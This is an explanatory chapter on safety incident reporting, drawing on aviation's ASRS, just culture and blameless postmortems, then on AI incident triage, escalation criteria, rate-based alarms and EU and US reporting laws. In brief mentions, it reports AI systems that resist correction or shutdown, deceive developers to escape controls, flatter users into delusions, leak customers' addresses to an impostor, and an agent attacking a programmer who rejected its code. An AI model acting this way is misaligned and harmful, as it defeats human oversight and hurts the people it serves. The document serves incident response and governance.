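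People sent in about 400 reports a month in the early days. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) counts 11,992 reports in June 2026, nearly half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. It also counts 35 alerts that month, about one for every 340 reports. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. Everyone who files gets a reply. In Reynard's time the returned strip came with a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest issue of the safety newsletter, because he expected people to stop writing if they saw no result.

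### Drawing the line between error and recklessness

Just culture is a rule for accountability that protects honest error but not recklessness or deliberate harm. A company that promised to forgive everything would protect people who endanger others on purpose, and would soon have to break its promise. The British psychologist James Reason set out the idea of just culture in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that staff will report freely only if they trust the organisation and know where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

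Reason's book offers a series of questions for finding that line, including whether the person intended the act and its result, and whether they knowingly broke a safe and workable procedure. Another question, now known as the substitution test, which Reason took from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston, is whether a competent peer with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the person won't prevent a repeat, because the next employee will face the same situation and probably make the same choice. Colleagues who answer this question should hear what the person knew at the time but not how events turned out, because almost any decision looks foolish once people know it led to harm.

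David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had studied aircraft maintenance errors, turned the idea into a guide for managers. His later version has three categories. The examples come from the insurer whose assistant disclosed a policyholder's address.

| Behaviour | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: a slip or an honest mistake | An analyst means to close one case and clicks on the one above it. | Support the analyst and redesign the screen. |
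| Risky habit: a choice whose danger the person does not see, or believes to be justified | Analysts read only the last message of each transcript because the queue is long. | Coach them and deal with the reason for the shortcut. |
| Recklessness: knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk | An engineer switches off the address filter on the live service to save an hour, after a colleague has warned him what could happen. | Discipline the engineer. |

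In this scheme, the response depends on the choice a person made, not on how much damage followed. The analyst who clicked on the wrong case gets the same treatment whether the mistake had trivial consequences or led to a burglary. Many managers find this hard to accept, and it may be even harder for victims.

The middle category causes most of the arguments, and the FAA treats it more strictly than Marx does. Marx would coach a person whose risky habit had become normal at work, while the FAA might suspend her licence. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a case about an airline captain who had landed at the wrong airport, a US appeals court explained "inadvertent" with two spilled cups of coffee. A person who turns suddenly and knocks a cup over has acted inadvertently. Someone who puts the cup on the very edge of a table has not, because he chose to put it there, even if he didn't want it to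 fall. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm article, describes a later pilot who lost the waiver for conduct that was neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, doubts that categories can settle such cases. In *Just Culture* (2007) he argues that recklessness is a judgement somebody makes about an act afterwards, so the important question is who has the authority to make it. If the manager who set the targets that made the analysts skim also decides whether their skimming was a habit or recklessness, staff will expect the answer that suits the manager. In his later work, Dekker moves away from classifying the offender and asks who has been hurt, what they need, and who has an obligation to meet that need. A company can keep Marx's table and still act on Dekker's objection by having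 people from outside the chain of command make the decision, including someone who does the same job as the person being judged.

### Blame-free reviews in software

Software companies adopted these ideas because their services fail often and the engineer who made the last change usually knows the most about why. After a failure, the team writes a review called a postmortem. John Allspaw, who led engineering operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described its approach in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) and drew openly on Dekker. Engineers at Etsy gave a detailed account, without fear of punishment, of what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they had assumed. Allspaw assumed that people take only actions that make sense to them at the time, so the review has to find out why the action made sense.

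Etsy's later guide for the people who run these meetings recommends "how" or "what" questions over "why" questions. Asking "Why didn't you check the alert?" invites an excuse, while asking "What were you looking at when the alert came in?" might reveal that the alert appeared on a screen nobody on that shift was using.

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) similarly advises reviewers to assume that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on the information they had. Google's teams also agree in advance which events require a review, such as any loss of data or a fault that the monitoring missed and a person found. Agreeing on this in advance matters for fairness as well as for learning, because staff will treat a review as a punishment if managers order one only when they are angry.

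Take the address leak at the insurer. A hurried manager might write:

> The customer's address leaked because the duty analyst ignored an urgent flag for 38 minutes.

A blame-free version might read:

> Software raised a flag at 10:02 and added it to a queue ordered by arrival time. Nothing marked it as urgent. The assistant disclosed the address at 10:05, and the analyst reached the flag at 10:40. The system had no rule that would have paused the account.

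The second version is longer and has more facts. It also corrects an error in the first, since the analyst could have prevented the leak only by opening the flag within three minutes. A reader of the second version would change the queue and add an automatic pause instead of retraining the analyst, as a reader of the first would.

A review that follows these rules can still be useless if the writers are so careful that they leave out what people did. Readers then can't follow the sequence of events. "A configuration change occurred" is blame-free, but readers learn almost nothing from it. Reviewers can replace names with roles, but they should keep every action and decision.

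### Whom the protection covers

An organisation that uses AI needs this protection most for its own staff. The typical case is someone who pastes secret material into a chatbot. In 2023, Samsung engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT for help with their work, and the company later banned such tools from its devices. A report on the first day is much more useful than one after a month, because the employer can quickly replace any passwords in the text, ask the chatbot's provider to delete it and warn the people it concerns. An employee who expects to lose her job for reporting the mistake has a strong reason to wait and hope that nobody notices.

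The protection should also cover the analyst who missed a flag, the engineer whose change to the system instructions broke a safeguard, and the clerk who passed on a chatbot's wrong answer. It doesn't cover the user who sets out to do harm. The man who posed as 31 policyholders had no mistake to report, and the transcript shows how he did it, so nobody needs his cooperation to find out.

A company can't copy aviation's method exactly. NASA can protect a pilot by removing her identity from her report, but an AI deployer's own logs often show which employee sent which text. In a team of five, colleagues will recognise who wrote a report even without a name. A company therefore has to rely more on a promise not to punish. It should state what happens if the security team finds the mistake in the logs before the employee reports it. A sensible model is the FAA's rule that a report within the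 time limit still counts, even if the regulator hears about the event from another source. The company can also separate the people who receive reports from those who decide on discipline, as the FAA did when it brought in NASA.

Three fictional cases at the insurer show where the line becomes hard to draw.

A claims handler pastes a customer's medical letter into a public chatbot to get a summary. She knows the rules forbid it, but the approved tool has been down for a week and her claims are overdue. The next morning she reports herself. Under the FAA's wording she would probably lose her protection, because she chose to break the rule. But the substitution test may support protecting her. If most of her colleagues did the same that week, she has exposed a risky habit that the insurer needed to know about, and dismissing her would ensure that nobody reports the other cases. The insurer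 should protect her, coach the whole team and get the approved tool working. If she does it again after the coaching, while the approved tool is available, she should not expect the same treatment.

At the end of a shift, an analyst at an insurer closes 60 flags in ten minutes, marking each one "reviewed" without reading the transcripts. One of them concerned a real threat, and a week later he admits what he did. The rushing and the false entries should be judged separately. Everyone may rush to meet a daily target, in which case the problem is the target. But marking unread transcripts as reviewed puts false entries in a record that other people rely on, and most versions of just culture would not protect that. Before disciplining him, the insurer should check whether the software lets analysts close a flag without marking it "reviewed". If it doesn't, its designers gave him no truthful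 way to clear the queue.

A customer mistypes his policy number, and the insurer's assistant shows him a stranger's address. He tries two more numbers to see whether it happens again, then sends the insurer screenshots. His second and third attempts were deliberate and broke the rules, and to a classifier he would look like the man who hunted for addresses. Rules written for staff don't cover him, but if the insurer threatens him, the next customer who finds a flaw will say nothing. Many software companies publish a separate promise to protect people like him, provided they look no further than they need to, keep none of the data and report the problem promptly. Such a promise would not cover him if he had collected 500 addresses or asked for money.

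In all three cases the insurer can bind only itself. For instance, if European data protection law applies, the insurer may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about a leak, even if it treats the person who caused it leniently.

### Shelter for the negligent

Critics say that these schemes let careless people escape punishment by filling in a form, and there is some truth in this. In its guidance on the ASRS data, the FAA acknowledges that people who have broken a rule may report in order to reduce their culpability, although it adds that this is becoming the exception. The FAA set its conditions in response to the same worry. The first waiver, in 1976, was broader and more lenient than the present one. The FAA tightened it in 1979 after a period of controversy, and Reynard thought that keeping the broad version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting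 programme.

The present terms still let the FAA deal with a dangerous pilot. It can record the violation, which then counts against her for five years, and it can act if the event suggests that she is not competent to fly. Similarly, an AI company can promise not to punish an analyst who reports a serious mistake and still move him to other work until he has been retrained, provided it explains that the move is a precaution and doesn't cut his pay.

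Protecting people who report mistakes still means that some who deserve a penalty will avoid one, and somebody they harmed may see that as an injustice. In return, the organisation hears about mistakes it would otherwise never have discovered, including those of careful people. This trade-off makes most sense for near misses, where nobody has been harmed and there is a lot to learn. It is hardest to justify after serious harm, and the ASRS excludes accidents altogether.

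### Fear of lawsuits

An employer's promise does not stop a customer from suing, and a frank account of what went wrong may help the customer win. Reynard lists liability among the reasons that accident investigations go wrong, because a surviving crew member who admits an error may face enormous consequences. Companies fear liability too. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks in their work. They found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation after a breach so that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. To protect that privilege, some lawyers tell investigators not to write a final report or to leave out their recommendations, which gives the company's engineers less to learn from.

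Collecting more reports of near misses is part of the answer. Reynard points out that most incidents lead to no liability, so the people involved have less to lose by being honest. If the clerk catches the wrong answer about flood cover in time, the customer has no loss to sue over, and the insurer can examine the fault openly. The record could still hurt the insurer later if the insurer ignores the fault and another customer relies on the same wrong answer. That risk gives the insurer a reason to fix the faults its staff report, though a nervous lawyer might conclude that the insurer is safer without such reports.

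Companies can also write records that would do them less damage in court. A review that lists times, actions and system states gives an opponent less to quote than one that calls a colleague careless. Deleting old reports helps too, but only on a schedule fixed in advance, because destroying evidence when a lawsuit is expected can break the law. Courts can also suspend the schedule. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would normally have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it over copyright.

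None of this removes the fear completely, and a company can't do so alone, because only a legislature can keep safety reports out of court. The US Congress did this for certain hospital reports in 2005, and several proposals for a national AI reporting system include similar protection.

### What voluntary reports cannot measure

The number of reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report. Suppose a company has 1,000 mishandled flags in a year and staff report 10% of them, or 100. The next year it introduces a blame-free policy, mishandled flags fall to 800, and staff report 15% of them, or 120. Reports have risen by 20% while mishandled flags have fallen by 20%, so a director who sees only the reports would wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

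In aviation, the number of reports can change sharply without a matching change in danger. Connell's *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting* lists 61 cabin crew reports in the ASRS database for 1997 and 388 for 1998. This rise followed NASA's introduction of a cabin crew form in 1997 and did not reflect a sixfold increase in danger. Controllers report less than pilots, who gain more from the waiver. Total ASRS reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is a poor measure of how safe each flight was.

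The content of the reports is uncertain as well. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify them. The FAA notes that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders later show. Voluntary reports cannot show how common a hazard is, however many there are, and the FAA advises against using the data for trends or distributions. It does consider the data very effective for finding hazards that need more study, and one good report is enough to establish that a hazard may exist.

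People still use the total number of reports as a measure of safety. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, which covers a similar programme for charter operators, describes a fall in reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working. It also says the foundation will monitor "Reporting Fatigue", which would also reduce the number of reports.

NASA tried to measure how often safety events happened by surveying a random sample of pilots, including those who would never file a report. Connors, Mauro and Statler's *The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)* (2012) describes 26,170 telephone interviews with airline pilots between 2001 and 2004, with a response rate of 81% among the eligible pilots reached. Interviewers asked each pilot how many hours they had flown recently and how often certain events had happened, which gave a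 rate. Of the 43 kinds of event common enough to analyse, 14 became less frequent, two more frequent, and 27 showed no significant trend.

But a random sample doesn't guarantee good data. According to *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009), the National Research Council concluded that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends. In its report, published by the National Academies, the council's committee found that a substantial share of the event counts were implausibly large. Pilots also seemed to round their flying hours, and the committee suggested that interviewers could have asked them to check their logbooks.

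A company with its own logs is in a better position, because it can check a random sample of cases instead of relying on memory. Suppose an audit of closed flags finds 40 that analysts mishandled, and staff had already reported six of them. The estimated reporting rate is 15%, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 29%. If the company repeats the audit every year, it can tell whether reports are rising because staff are making more mistakes or because they are reporting a larger share of them. This does not work for mistakes that leave no trace in the logs, such as pasting text into a chatbot on a private phone.

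### Did reporting make flying safer?

Nobody has shown that blame-free reporting caused the fall in airline accidents, though people who recommend it to other industries often give it the credit. The two trends did occur together, but Boeing's yearly accident statistics show that the fatal accident rate of jet airliners fell most steeply in the 1960s, before the ASRS existed. Many other things also improved over the same decades, and Reynard himself begins with better aircraft, electronics and air traffic control. The crash that led to the ASRS also led the FAA to require large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground.

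To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare, for example, similar countries that introduced reporting at different times and changed little else. But the ASRS opened to the whole United States at once. NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable". Reynard agreed that no one can document an event that didn't happen, but he thought it reasonable to say the system had saved lives.

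His claim is plausible because some changes can be traced to reports. NASA says that ASRS data contributed to the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight, and to the early development of collision warning systems. NASA is describing its own programme, so it may overstate the programme's part. If reports helped bring about these measures, and the measures prevented accidents, then reporting deserves some of the credit, though how much is unknown.

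People can also report a danger for years without anyone removing it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided beside Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that several reporting systems already held accounts of close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport. Some involved airliners approaching runway 33, where the airliner in the collision was about to land. Pilots and controllers had reported that helicopters were flying too high and that handling both kinds of traffic at once strained controllers. Flight-tracking data showed 348 encounters at 500 feet or less on two of the area's helicopter routes between January 2018 and February 2025.

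The NTSB, the US accident investigation board that Homendy chairs, found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had neither analysed such data sufficiently nor acted on it in time. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, the board also heard that the FAA mostly reviewed the encounters one at a time, asking whether somebody had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. Staff feared retaliation, and the regulator's written promise had not protected them from the disapproval of their own managers, who often discouraged reports because these made the facility look bad.

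The August 2026 issue of NASA's newsletter carries a similar warning about Teterboro Airport, near New York. A controller at the radar facility that guides aircraft towards the airport describes a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet coming in to land, and begs for someone to review the approach. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller writes.

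## Deciding which cases are serious enough to escalate

The controllers at Teterboro had a way to report the danger, but nobody had to answer them by a deadline. A triage rule creates that duty through a written agreement on how to grade a case, who decides what to do about it, how long that person has, and what happens if nobody responds.

AI companies' published safety frameworks take different approaches to escalation, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. RAND also found no clear threshold for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

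### The parts of a triage rule

An analyst grades each case on severity, urgency and confidence. Severity is how bad the harm is or could become. Microsoft advises companies to weigh the setting, the people affected and the type of content as well as the number of records involved. A wrong answer about medicine is worse than a wrong answer in a quiz, even if both reach the same number of people.

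Urgency is how quickly the harm will grow or become permanent. If the insurer's assistant misstates the flood cover on a policy that starts next month, the mistake could cost a family its savings, but staff have weeks to correct it. A man coaxing addresses out of the assistant may succeed within minutes.

Confidence is how sure the analyst is that the case is real. Low confidence should limit what the company does, but it shouldn't keep the case from a decision-maker. Suppose pausing an innocent customer's account costs the insurer $20 in goodwill, while failing to pause a real impostor costs $10,000. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real impostor is above about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. Closing an innocent customer's account for good might cost $500, so closure is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 5%.

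The rest of the rule covers who acts and when. The insurer's version might look like this, with each case graded by the harm it could do:

| Severity | Example | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | The assistant is curt with a customer. | Team leader | Weekly review | The case goes to the top of next week's list. |
| Minor | A clerk corrects a wrong answer before the customer relies on it. | Product manager | Three working days | The head of customer services decides. |
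| Substantial | An impostor obtains one policyholder's address. | Head of fraud | One hour | The duty manager decides, and the account stays paused. |
| Severe or catastrophic | The assistant gives out hundreds of addresses, or someone uses one to find and attack a policyholder. | Chief operating officer | 15 minutes | The on-call engineer switches the assistant off. |

The last column is easy to leave out, and omitting it does the most damage at night and on holidays. The fallback should be a step that staff can easily undo. Even a 15-minute limit would have been too slow for the address leak of 12 October. When harm can happen that fast, software has to pause the account first, and a person can review the pause afterwards.

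Microsoft suggests that staff be able to take at least one containment step within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. They then have the rest of the first day to block variants of the problem, and days or weeks to fix its source. Each stage has its own owner and triggers for escalating further.

### Eight questions about a serious case

The most detailed public attempt to write such a rule for AI concerns governments. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examines when an incident needs countries to work together, and uses "escalation" to mean moving from national handling to international coordination. An assessor works through eight criteria, then escalates the incident, alerts other countries or discards it.

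1. **Was AI a cause?** If not, the assessor discards the case. If the evidence is weak, the case stays open while someone gathers more.
2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws exclude military uses, for example.
3. **Is it one of three emergencies?** These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without confirmed containment; and a system that its developer cannot be sure of correcting or shutting down. Any of them means immediate escalation.
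4. **Does it share a cause with other recent cases?** If so, the assessor adds up their harm and judges them together.
5. **How bad is the harm?** The assessor finds the type of harm and grades it on a five-level scale. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) means escalation.
6. **Is it crossing borders?** Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions means escalation. If harm is still spreading across borders, the result is escalation or an alert, depending on whether other countries must help to contain it and whether it can be reversed.
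7. **Is there permanent damage that affects other countries?** This can mean escalation even after the incident itself is contained.
8. **Was it a near miss?** If the harm would have been severe and the same failure could happen elsewhere, the result is an alert.

The team started with 27 candidate criteria. It rejected the user's intent as a criterion because assessors rarely know it at the start, and because health authorities respond to an outbreak whether or not somebody caused it deliberately. Likewise, a company needs to respond just as quickly to an exposed address whether or not somebody exposed it on purpose, though intent matters a great deal when the insurer decides whether to investigate a customer.

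To judge whether damage is permanent, the assessor asks whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. Answering these questions may take years, so the assessor starts from the worst case that fits the evidence and revises it later. Gomez and colleagues take this idea from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping the option to decide later has a value of its own when an action may do permanent damage and more information is expected. An assessor who downgrades a case too early loses that option.

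A company can adapt most of these questions by replacing "another country" with "another team" or "another customer".

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents and on variations of them.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure | Escalate | A severe event with a clear AI role |
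| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Harm in at least twelve jurisdictions |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Cross-border harm, including deaths |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made news and video | Escalate | Severe harm once linked incidents were pooled |
| A linked network seeded the internet with propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm once linked incidents were pooled |
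| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left about 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert | A near miss that could recur on other platforms |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Limited harm, but a warning about other agents |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
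| OpenAI did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause of the shooting |

The variations show that confirmed AI help with making the ricin would have led to immediate escalation. Evidence that criminals had used the Moltbook tokens to move money would have done the same, but through the severity question.

Half of the ten incidents led to escalation, but this proportion can't be used to estimate how often real cases should be escalated, because the team picked incidents to cover different risks and to probe difficult cases. Two of the incidents also overlap, since the propaganda network was part of the wider Russian campaign. The people who wrote the criteria also scored the cases, and they had no independent set of correct answers to check their scores against. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have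 judged some cases differently.

The paper applies its own criteria inconsistently. Its second criterion excludes no field of use, yet the targeting case was discarded in the test as military. Its first criterion keeps a case open when evidence of an AI role is weak, yet the ricin case was discarded while that role was unknown. The paper also scores the Grok images, taken together, at level 3 in the detailed results and at level 4 to 5 in the discussion. The case would have escalated at either score because the harm had crossed borders, but the same difference could decide whether a case confined to one country is escalated.

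The test is more useful as a rehearsal than as a measure of accuracy. It showed the team which questions an assessor can't answer. A company can find this out cheaply by having two analysts grade twenty old cases separately and then discuss the ones they graded differently.

From the test and a comparison with existing laws, Gomez and colleagues identified four reasons why rules miss serious cases.

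### Waiting for confirmed harm

Many rules apply only after somebody has been hurt. A developer that discovers the theft of a model's weights may never learn what the thief does with them, and anyone later harmed may not know that a stolen model was involved. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest mapping who can observe each stage of an incident, to find rules that require evidence the person applying them will never have.

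Public health has dealt with this problem by listing certain diseases. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty overseen by the World Health Organization, a government must report even a single case of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials answer four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it may spread abroad, and notify the organisation if at least two answers are yes.

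The three emergencies in the third criterion form a similar list for AI. Gomez and colleagues would reserve it for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm.

The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can confirm smallpox, but no test can confirm that a chatbot gave "expert-level" help with a weapon. A specialist has to read the conversation and judge. If every classifier flag for weapons counted as an emergency, false alarms would soon overwhelm the responders. A developer therefore needs a specialist on call, and the automatic duty to escalate should begin when the specialist confirms the flag.

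### Judging events one at a time

In January 2026, thousands of people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. They made the requests in public replies, and the images appeared on X. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour. The research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10% of the content it recovered sexualised minors.

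At 6,700 images an hour, reviewers would have had to check almost two a second. If each image took 30 seconds, keeping up would have required 56 people working without a break. Reviewing images one at a time would also have missed the problem. Gomez and colleagues put a typical single image at level 2 or 3, below the threshold for escalation, so reviewers who followed the rule correctly would have escalated nothing. The images all came from the same feature, but the users had not coordinated, so investigating any one account would have found no wider plot.

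The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major technical incidents. A firm must treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Suppose a bank's faulty router causes three outages in four months, each affecting a different 40,000 clients. No single outage reaches DORA's threshold of 100,000 clients, but together they affect 120,000.

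Gomez and colleagues adapt this to AI with three kinds of shared cause and a time window for each:

| Shared cause | Example | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The same model, dataset or software component | About 30 days |
| Context | The same kind of product or group of users, such as companion chatbots | About 60 days |
| Capability | The same behaviour in different models, such as flattery | About 90 days |

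A single company can usually match cases only by their technical causes. Someone needs records from several companies to discover that their chatbots are all flattering people into delusions.

The windows can also split a chain of related cases. If three incidents occur on days 1, 25 and 50, each falls within 30 days of the one before. A fourth on day 85 falls outside the window, so an assessor would judge it alone. Gomez and colleagues had this problem with the Russian campaign, and they have no procedure for reopening an expired window when new evidence connects older cases. A company's rule should let an analyst reopen one.

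Pooling can also be too broad. If "the model made something up" counts as a shared cause, nearly every wrong answer belongs to one incident that never closes. The shared cause has to be narrow enough for one team to fix.

Even when pooled, the Grok images exposed faults in the severity scale. Its upper levels depend on tangible outcomes such as deaths and financial loss, and it has no good measure for humiliation or distress. The images scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine categories. The presence of children among the victims did not change the score either. Gomez and colleagues recommend raising the severity when a case affects a vulnerable group, which matches Microsoft's advice to weigh who is affected.

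*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems for making such images, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers general systems that foreseeably produce the images and lack reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards include measures to correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported. A provider that logs thousands of complaints and treats each as minor would struggle to argue that its safeguards were reasonable.

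### Thresholds nobody can measure

One kind of serious incident under the AI Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An analyst on a night shift can't apply that, because she would have to know every relevant obligation, decide what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in the logs. "Serious harm to a person's health" is clearer, but a developer rarely learns about its users' health. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of the terms in its definition vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) was an attempt to clarify them.

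Numerical thresholds are easier to apply but exclude cases just below them. California's definition of a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident that seriously injured 50 people and caused $900 million in damage would not qualify.

Gomez and colleagues recommend translating legal terms in advance into things that staff can measure. The insurer might require a lawyer to look at the figures the same day if its software rejects claims from one nationality at least 10 percentage points more often than claims from others. This gives the analyst a number she can check, but it can only start a legal review, because a gap that large may have a lawful explanation and a smaller one may be unlawful.

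### Harm that continues all the time

Some harm is ongoing, with no beginning or end that a log could record. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of crises such as psychosis or mania. They also cite a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found a potential for severe distortion of users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000. These figures do not show that the chatbots caused the problems. Even so, a rule that escalates every harmful event would keep ongoing harm permanently escalated, and staff would stop paying attention to it. If they accept it as normal, they may not notice when it gets worse.

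The remedy is to raise an alarm when the rate of misuse changes. Financial regulators treat fraud this way. Some fraud always occurs, and they step in when losses exceed an agreed limit.

Suppose a service has a million conversations every week, and reviewers confirm an average of 100 cases a week of one type of misuse. If the cases are independent, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here 10. Most weekly counts will therefore fall between 80 and 120 even if the underlying rate of misuse stays the same. The table compares three possible alarms for a company that tracks either one type of misuse or 20.

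| Alarm | False alarms a year, one type | False alarms a year, 20 types | Chance of noticing a 25% rise | Chance of noticing a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or more cases in a week | 1.5 | 30 | 68% in the first week | 99% in the first week |
| 130 or more cases in a week | 0.12 | 2.4 | 34% in the first week | 96% in the first week |
| 120 or more in two successive weeks | 0.04 | 0.8 | 47% by the end of the second week | 99% by the end of the second week |

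An alarm at 120 seems reasonable for one type of misuse. With 20 types, there will be more than one false alarm every two weeks, and staff will learn to ignore the alarms. Waiting for a second high week removes nearly all the false alarms but delays the response by a week, which is acceptable for a slow rise in spam but not for something like the Grok images. A company can use both a high limit that triggers an immediate response and a lower one that triggers a response only when exceeded two weeks in a row.

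Real counts vary more than this calculation assumes, because one person with many accounts can produce 30 cases in an afternoon. If the true standard deviation is 20 instead of 10, the alarm at 120 will go off falsely in about one week in six. A company should set its limits from its own past counts, divided by the number of conversations so that growth in usage does not look like growth in misuse. It also has to recalculate the baseline whenever it changes the classifier.

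A baseline that moves with recent data can miss slow growth. If misuse grows by 3% a month and the company compares each week only with the month before, the count will double in two years, possibly without the trend triggering an alarm. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier would reveal the growth.

Rate alarms do not work for rare events. If a type of misuse occurs four times a week on average, a rise to six is well within the usual variation. Rare threats need an alarm that a single event can set off. Rate alarms also detect only changes, so they can't be used to judge whether the usual level of misuse is acceptable. Gomez and colleagues note that without agreed limits, each developer in effect decides for itself how much continuing harm to tolerate.

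### Legal triggers and deadlines

Companies must report some cases to a public authority, whatever their own rules are. The EU and California definitions and deadlines below are as Sidhu and colleagues describe them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office gave the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

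| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | 2 August 2026 |
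| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable | Tampering with or theft of weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
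| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same events as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |

The reporting duty in Article 73 kept its start date of 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus postponed much of the law on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit decisions. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows that the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* also records the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products.

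In practice, the reporting duty may reach few companies before the end of 2027. The Omnibus postponed Section 1, which determines which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to report on. The Omnibus also confirms a grace period under which designs on the market before a cut-off date carry no additional obligations unless they change. AI in machinery will come under separate rules, due by August 2028. A cautious provider would report anyway, because the law does not clearly permit it to wait.

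Article 55 has no such gap. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those behind the best-known chatbots. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a reporting template the Commission has published for these models, and notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance should ease some of the fear of liability.

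These laws have the faults that Gomez and colleagues describe. In California, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. Only the California law's clause on deceptive models requires developers to report before anyone is harmed. Neither that law nor the binding text of the AI Act requires companies to report near misses as such. The Grok images would probably not have met California's definition, which doesn't cover humiliation or violations of privacy. They might have counted as a breach of fundamental rights in the EU if the AI Act had applied to the system at the time.

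New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer that takes three weeks to decide may still report on time. The log should therefore record both when staff first saw the evidence and when they made that decision. The triage form can list the legal triggers as yes-or-no questions and give the name of a lawyer the analyst can call at any hour, because a 24-hour deadline leaves little time to find out whom to call.

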